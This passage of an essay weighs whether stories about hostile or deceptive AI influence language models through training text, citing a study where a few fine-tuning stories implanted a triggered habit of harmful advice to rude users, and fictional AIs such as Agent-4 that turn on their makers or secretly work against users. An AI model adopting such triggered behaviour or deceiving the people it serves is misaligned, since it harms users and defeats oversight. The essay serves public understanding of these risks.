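A single novel adds almost nothing to a model's training text. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of bad examples throughout training. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, so they added the equivalent of about 42,000 novels. This raised the rate of bad choices before post-training by six points on one set of questions and not at all on another.

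A few stories can change a model's behavior if a developer uses them at the end of training. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories. In 100 of them, a helpful person responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Novelists have little to fear from this result, because a developer would have to choose their book for similar training for it to have this effect.

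All the characters in those stories were human, so removing every evil robot character from the training text might still leave plenty of bad examples. The researchers also found that a model picks up more from characters who resemble it. When helpful characters often talked about bees and dismissive ones about crows, the model mostly talked about bees.

If the same is true of AI characters, the Terminator may influence models less than a polite assistant who secretly works against its users. That would be awkward for the movement, because its writers have spent years trying to replace stories like The Terminator with stories about deceptive assistants. This is only a guess from an experiment on very short stories, but it suggests that a more realistic plot isn't automatically safer for models.

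I don't think any of this is a good reason to stop writing such stories. The AI Futures Project argues that the benefit of getting more people to think about AI far outweighs any harm one extra scenario could do, and the numbers above support that. A science fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article goes further, arguing that instrumental convergence would lead real AIs to misbehave whatever they had read. If so, stopping would leave the public less prepared for the danger without reducing it.

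Developers are also much better placed to deal with the problem, because they choose the training text and can leave stories out, label them as bad examples or add better ones. Tice and colleagues don't recommend removing all discussion of hostile AI, partly because models would then be worse at helping with safety research and at explaining the risks to officials.

Some writers could still ask AI companies to exclude their work. A commenter on Turner's essay urged website owners to block the programs that collect training text. Exclusion would do little for a popular novel, since models would still learn the plot from reviews and summaries. It makes more sense for test transcripts or a detailed account of how an AI could get past a real monitoring system, because a model might learn a method from them as well as a role to imitate.

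Making every AI in the plot behave well would ruin most warnings, but smaller changes would barely weaken them. An author could include an AI that considers betraying people and explains why it won't, as many of Tice and colleagues' good examples do. It also seems sensible not to name a villain after a real model. The AI Futures Project mentions an expert who worries more about text describing a particular model than about text on AIs in general.

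Agent-4, the AI that turns on its makers in *AI 2027*, has an invented name, but the story's authors acknowledge that if it proved "eerily accurate", a future AI might identify with Agent-4 rather than with the Terminator. They thought this unlikely at the time, before real events began to catch up with the story's timeline.
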